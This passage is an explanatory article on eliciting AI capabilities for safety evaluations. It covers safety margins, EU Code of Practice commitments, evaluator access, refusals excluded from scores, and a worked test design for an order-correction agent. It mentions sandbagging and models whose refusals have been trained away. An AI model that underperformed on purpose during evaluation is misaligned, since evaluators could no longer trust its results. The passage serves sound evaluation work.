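Fine-tuning can also fail without any deception. Evaluators often train a model to imitate human demonstrations, but the model's best approach may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to work like the humans might do worse. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem, but only if the grader can recognise good work.

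Goemans and colleagues suggest using conservative thresholds to cover what elicitation misses. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 70% of a set of tasks, and its evaluators reach 58%. That 12-point margin may be too small, since the attackers in the Princeton study gained at least 23 points for less than $36. The right margin depends on the tasks and the attacker, so a developer would need evidence from similar improvement experiments to justify its choice.

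The template also leaves some assumptions without evidence, including that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation. A developer who has filled in every other part can still conclude only that the model probably lacks the ability under stated conditions. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could attach a probability to each claim. If six independent assumptions each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 74%.

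### EU requirements and evaluators' access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns some of these ideas into commitments for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, they commit to using at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations and to minimising the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The elicitation should match what realistic misusers could do and the harnesses and tools the model is expected to be used with. Developers therefore need different test conditions for different risks, and a test that was state of the art at release may not be a year later.

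The code also asks companies to give evaluators adequate access, time and computing resources, without which they may be unable to test the claim. An evaluator with access only to a public product can change the prompts, harness and number of attempts. But both elicitation methods that Redwood Research analyses require more access than that. One uses a "helpful-only" model, trained to follow instructions without refusing, and the other fine-tunes the model on the dangerous task.

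In AgentCyberRange's network tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped for safety reasons in 12 runs, and Liu, Dai and colleagues excluded those runs from its score. Excluding them doesn't quite fit a claim about ordinary users of the public product or a claim about someone who has stolen the weights and trained the refusals away. For the first claim, the refusals should count as failures, because users would get them too. For the second, the evaluators would need to run those tasks on a helpful-only version of the model.

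Outside evaluators with limited access can still reach useful conclusions, especially when they find that a model can do something. If they get a model to do something dangerous through the public product, better access would only strengthen the finding. If they fail, they can conclude only that the model didn't do it with the methods available to them, and their report should list the methods they couldn't use.

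### From a claim to a test

Suppose the wholesaler wants to know whether an agent will correctly handle at least 80% of the order corrections that its clerks receive over the next three months, for no more than 50 cents each. The conditions of the test follow from that claim:

| Part of the test | What the evaluators allow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200 real requests from last month, in order of arrival, which no developer has seen | The agent will do the same kind of work |
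| Documents | The whole manual, including the appendix of worked queries | The company will supply it |
| Credentials | A clerk's login to a copy of the database as it stood when each request arrived | The agent will have a clerk's rights |
| Memory | Notes from earlier requests, starting with none | The agent will keep notes after release |
| Human help | One question per request, which a clerk answers without suggesting a solution | Clerks will be available, but busy |
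| Attempts | One final correction | A wrong correction affects a real customer |
| Budget | 50 cents per request, including the cost of reading the manual | This is the limit in the claim |

The agent gets 172 of the 200 requests (86%) right within the budget. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 91%, so the result supports the claim for work like last month's. The interval is approximate because the agent's notes from one request can affect the next.

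But the company plans to start accepting returns next month, which will add new status codes and a new chapter to the manual. The evaluators write 20 returns requests and give the agent the draft chapter. It gets 11 right, or 55%. If returns make up a tenth of future requests, the expected overall rate is 83%, and the claim still holds. If they make up a quarter, the rate falls to 78%. The claim stops holding when returns exceed about a fifth of requests, but this threshold is uncertain because, with only 20 requests tested, the 55% could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The company could test more returns requests before relying on the agent, or leave returns to its clerks at first.

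The 86% would do little to support a claim that an intruder with a clerk's password couldn't use the agent to steal customer records. To test that claim, the evaluators would need to set theft as the task and keep the clerk's login, but give the agent many attempts, let it revise its instructions after each failure, and use a version that doesn't refuse. They would also have to base the budget on what the records are worth to a thief. If the records would sell for $20,000, a failed test that cost 50 cents is almost no evidence that they are safe.
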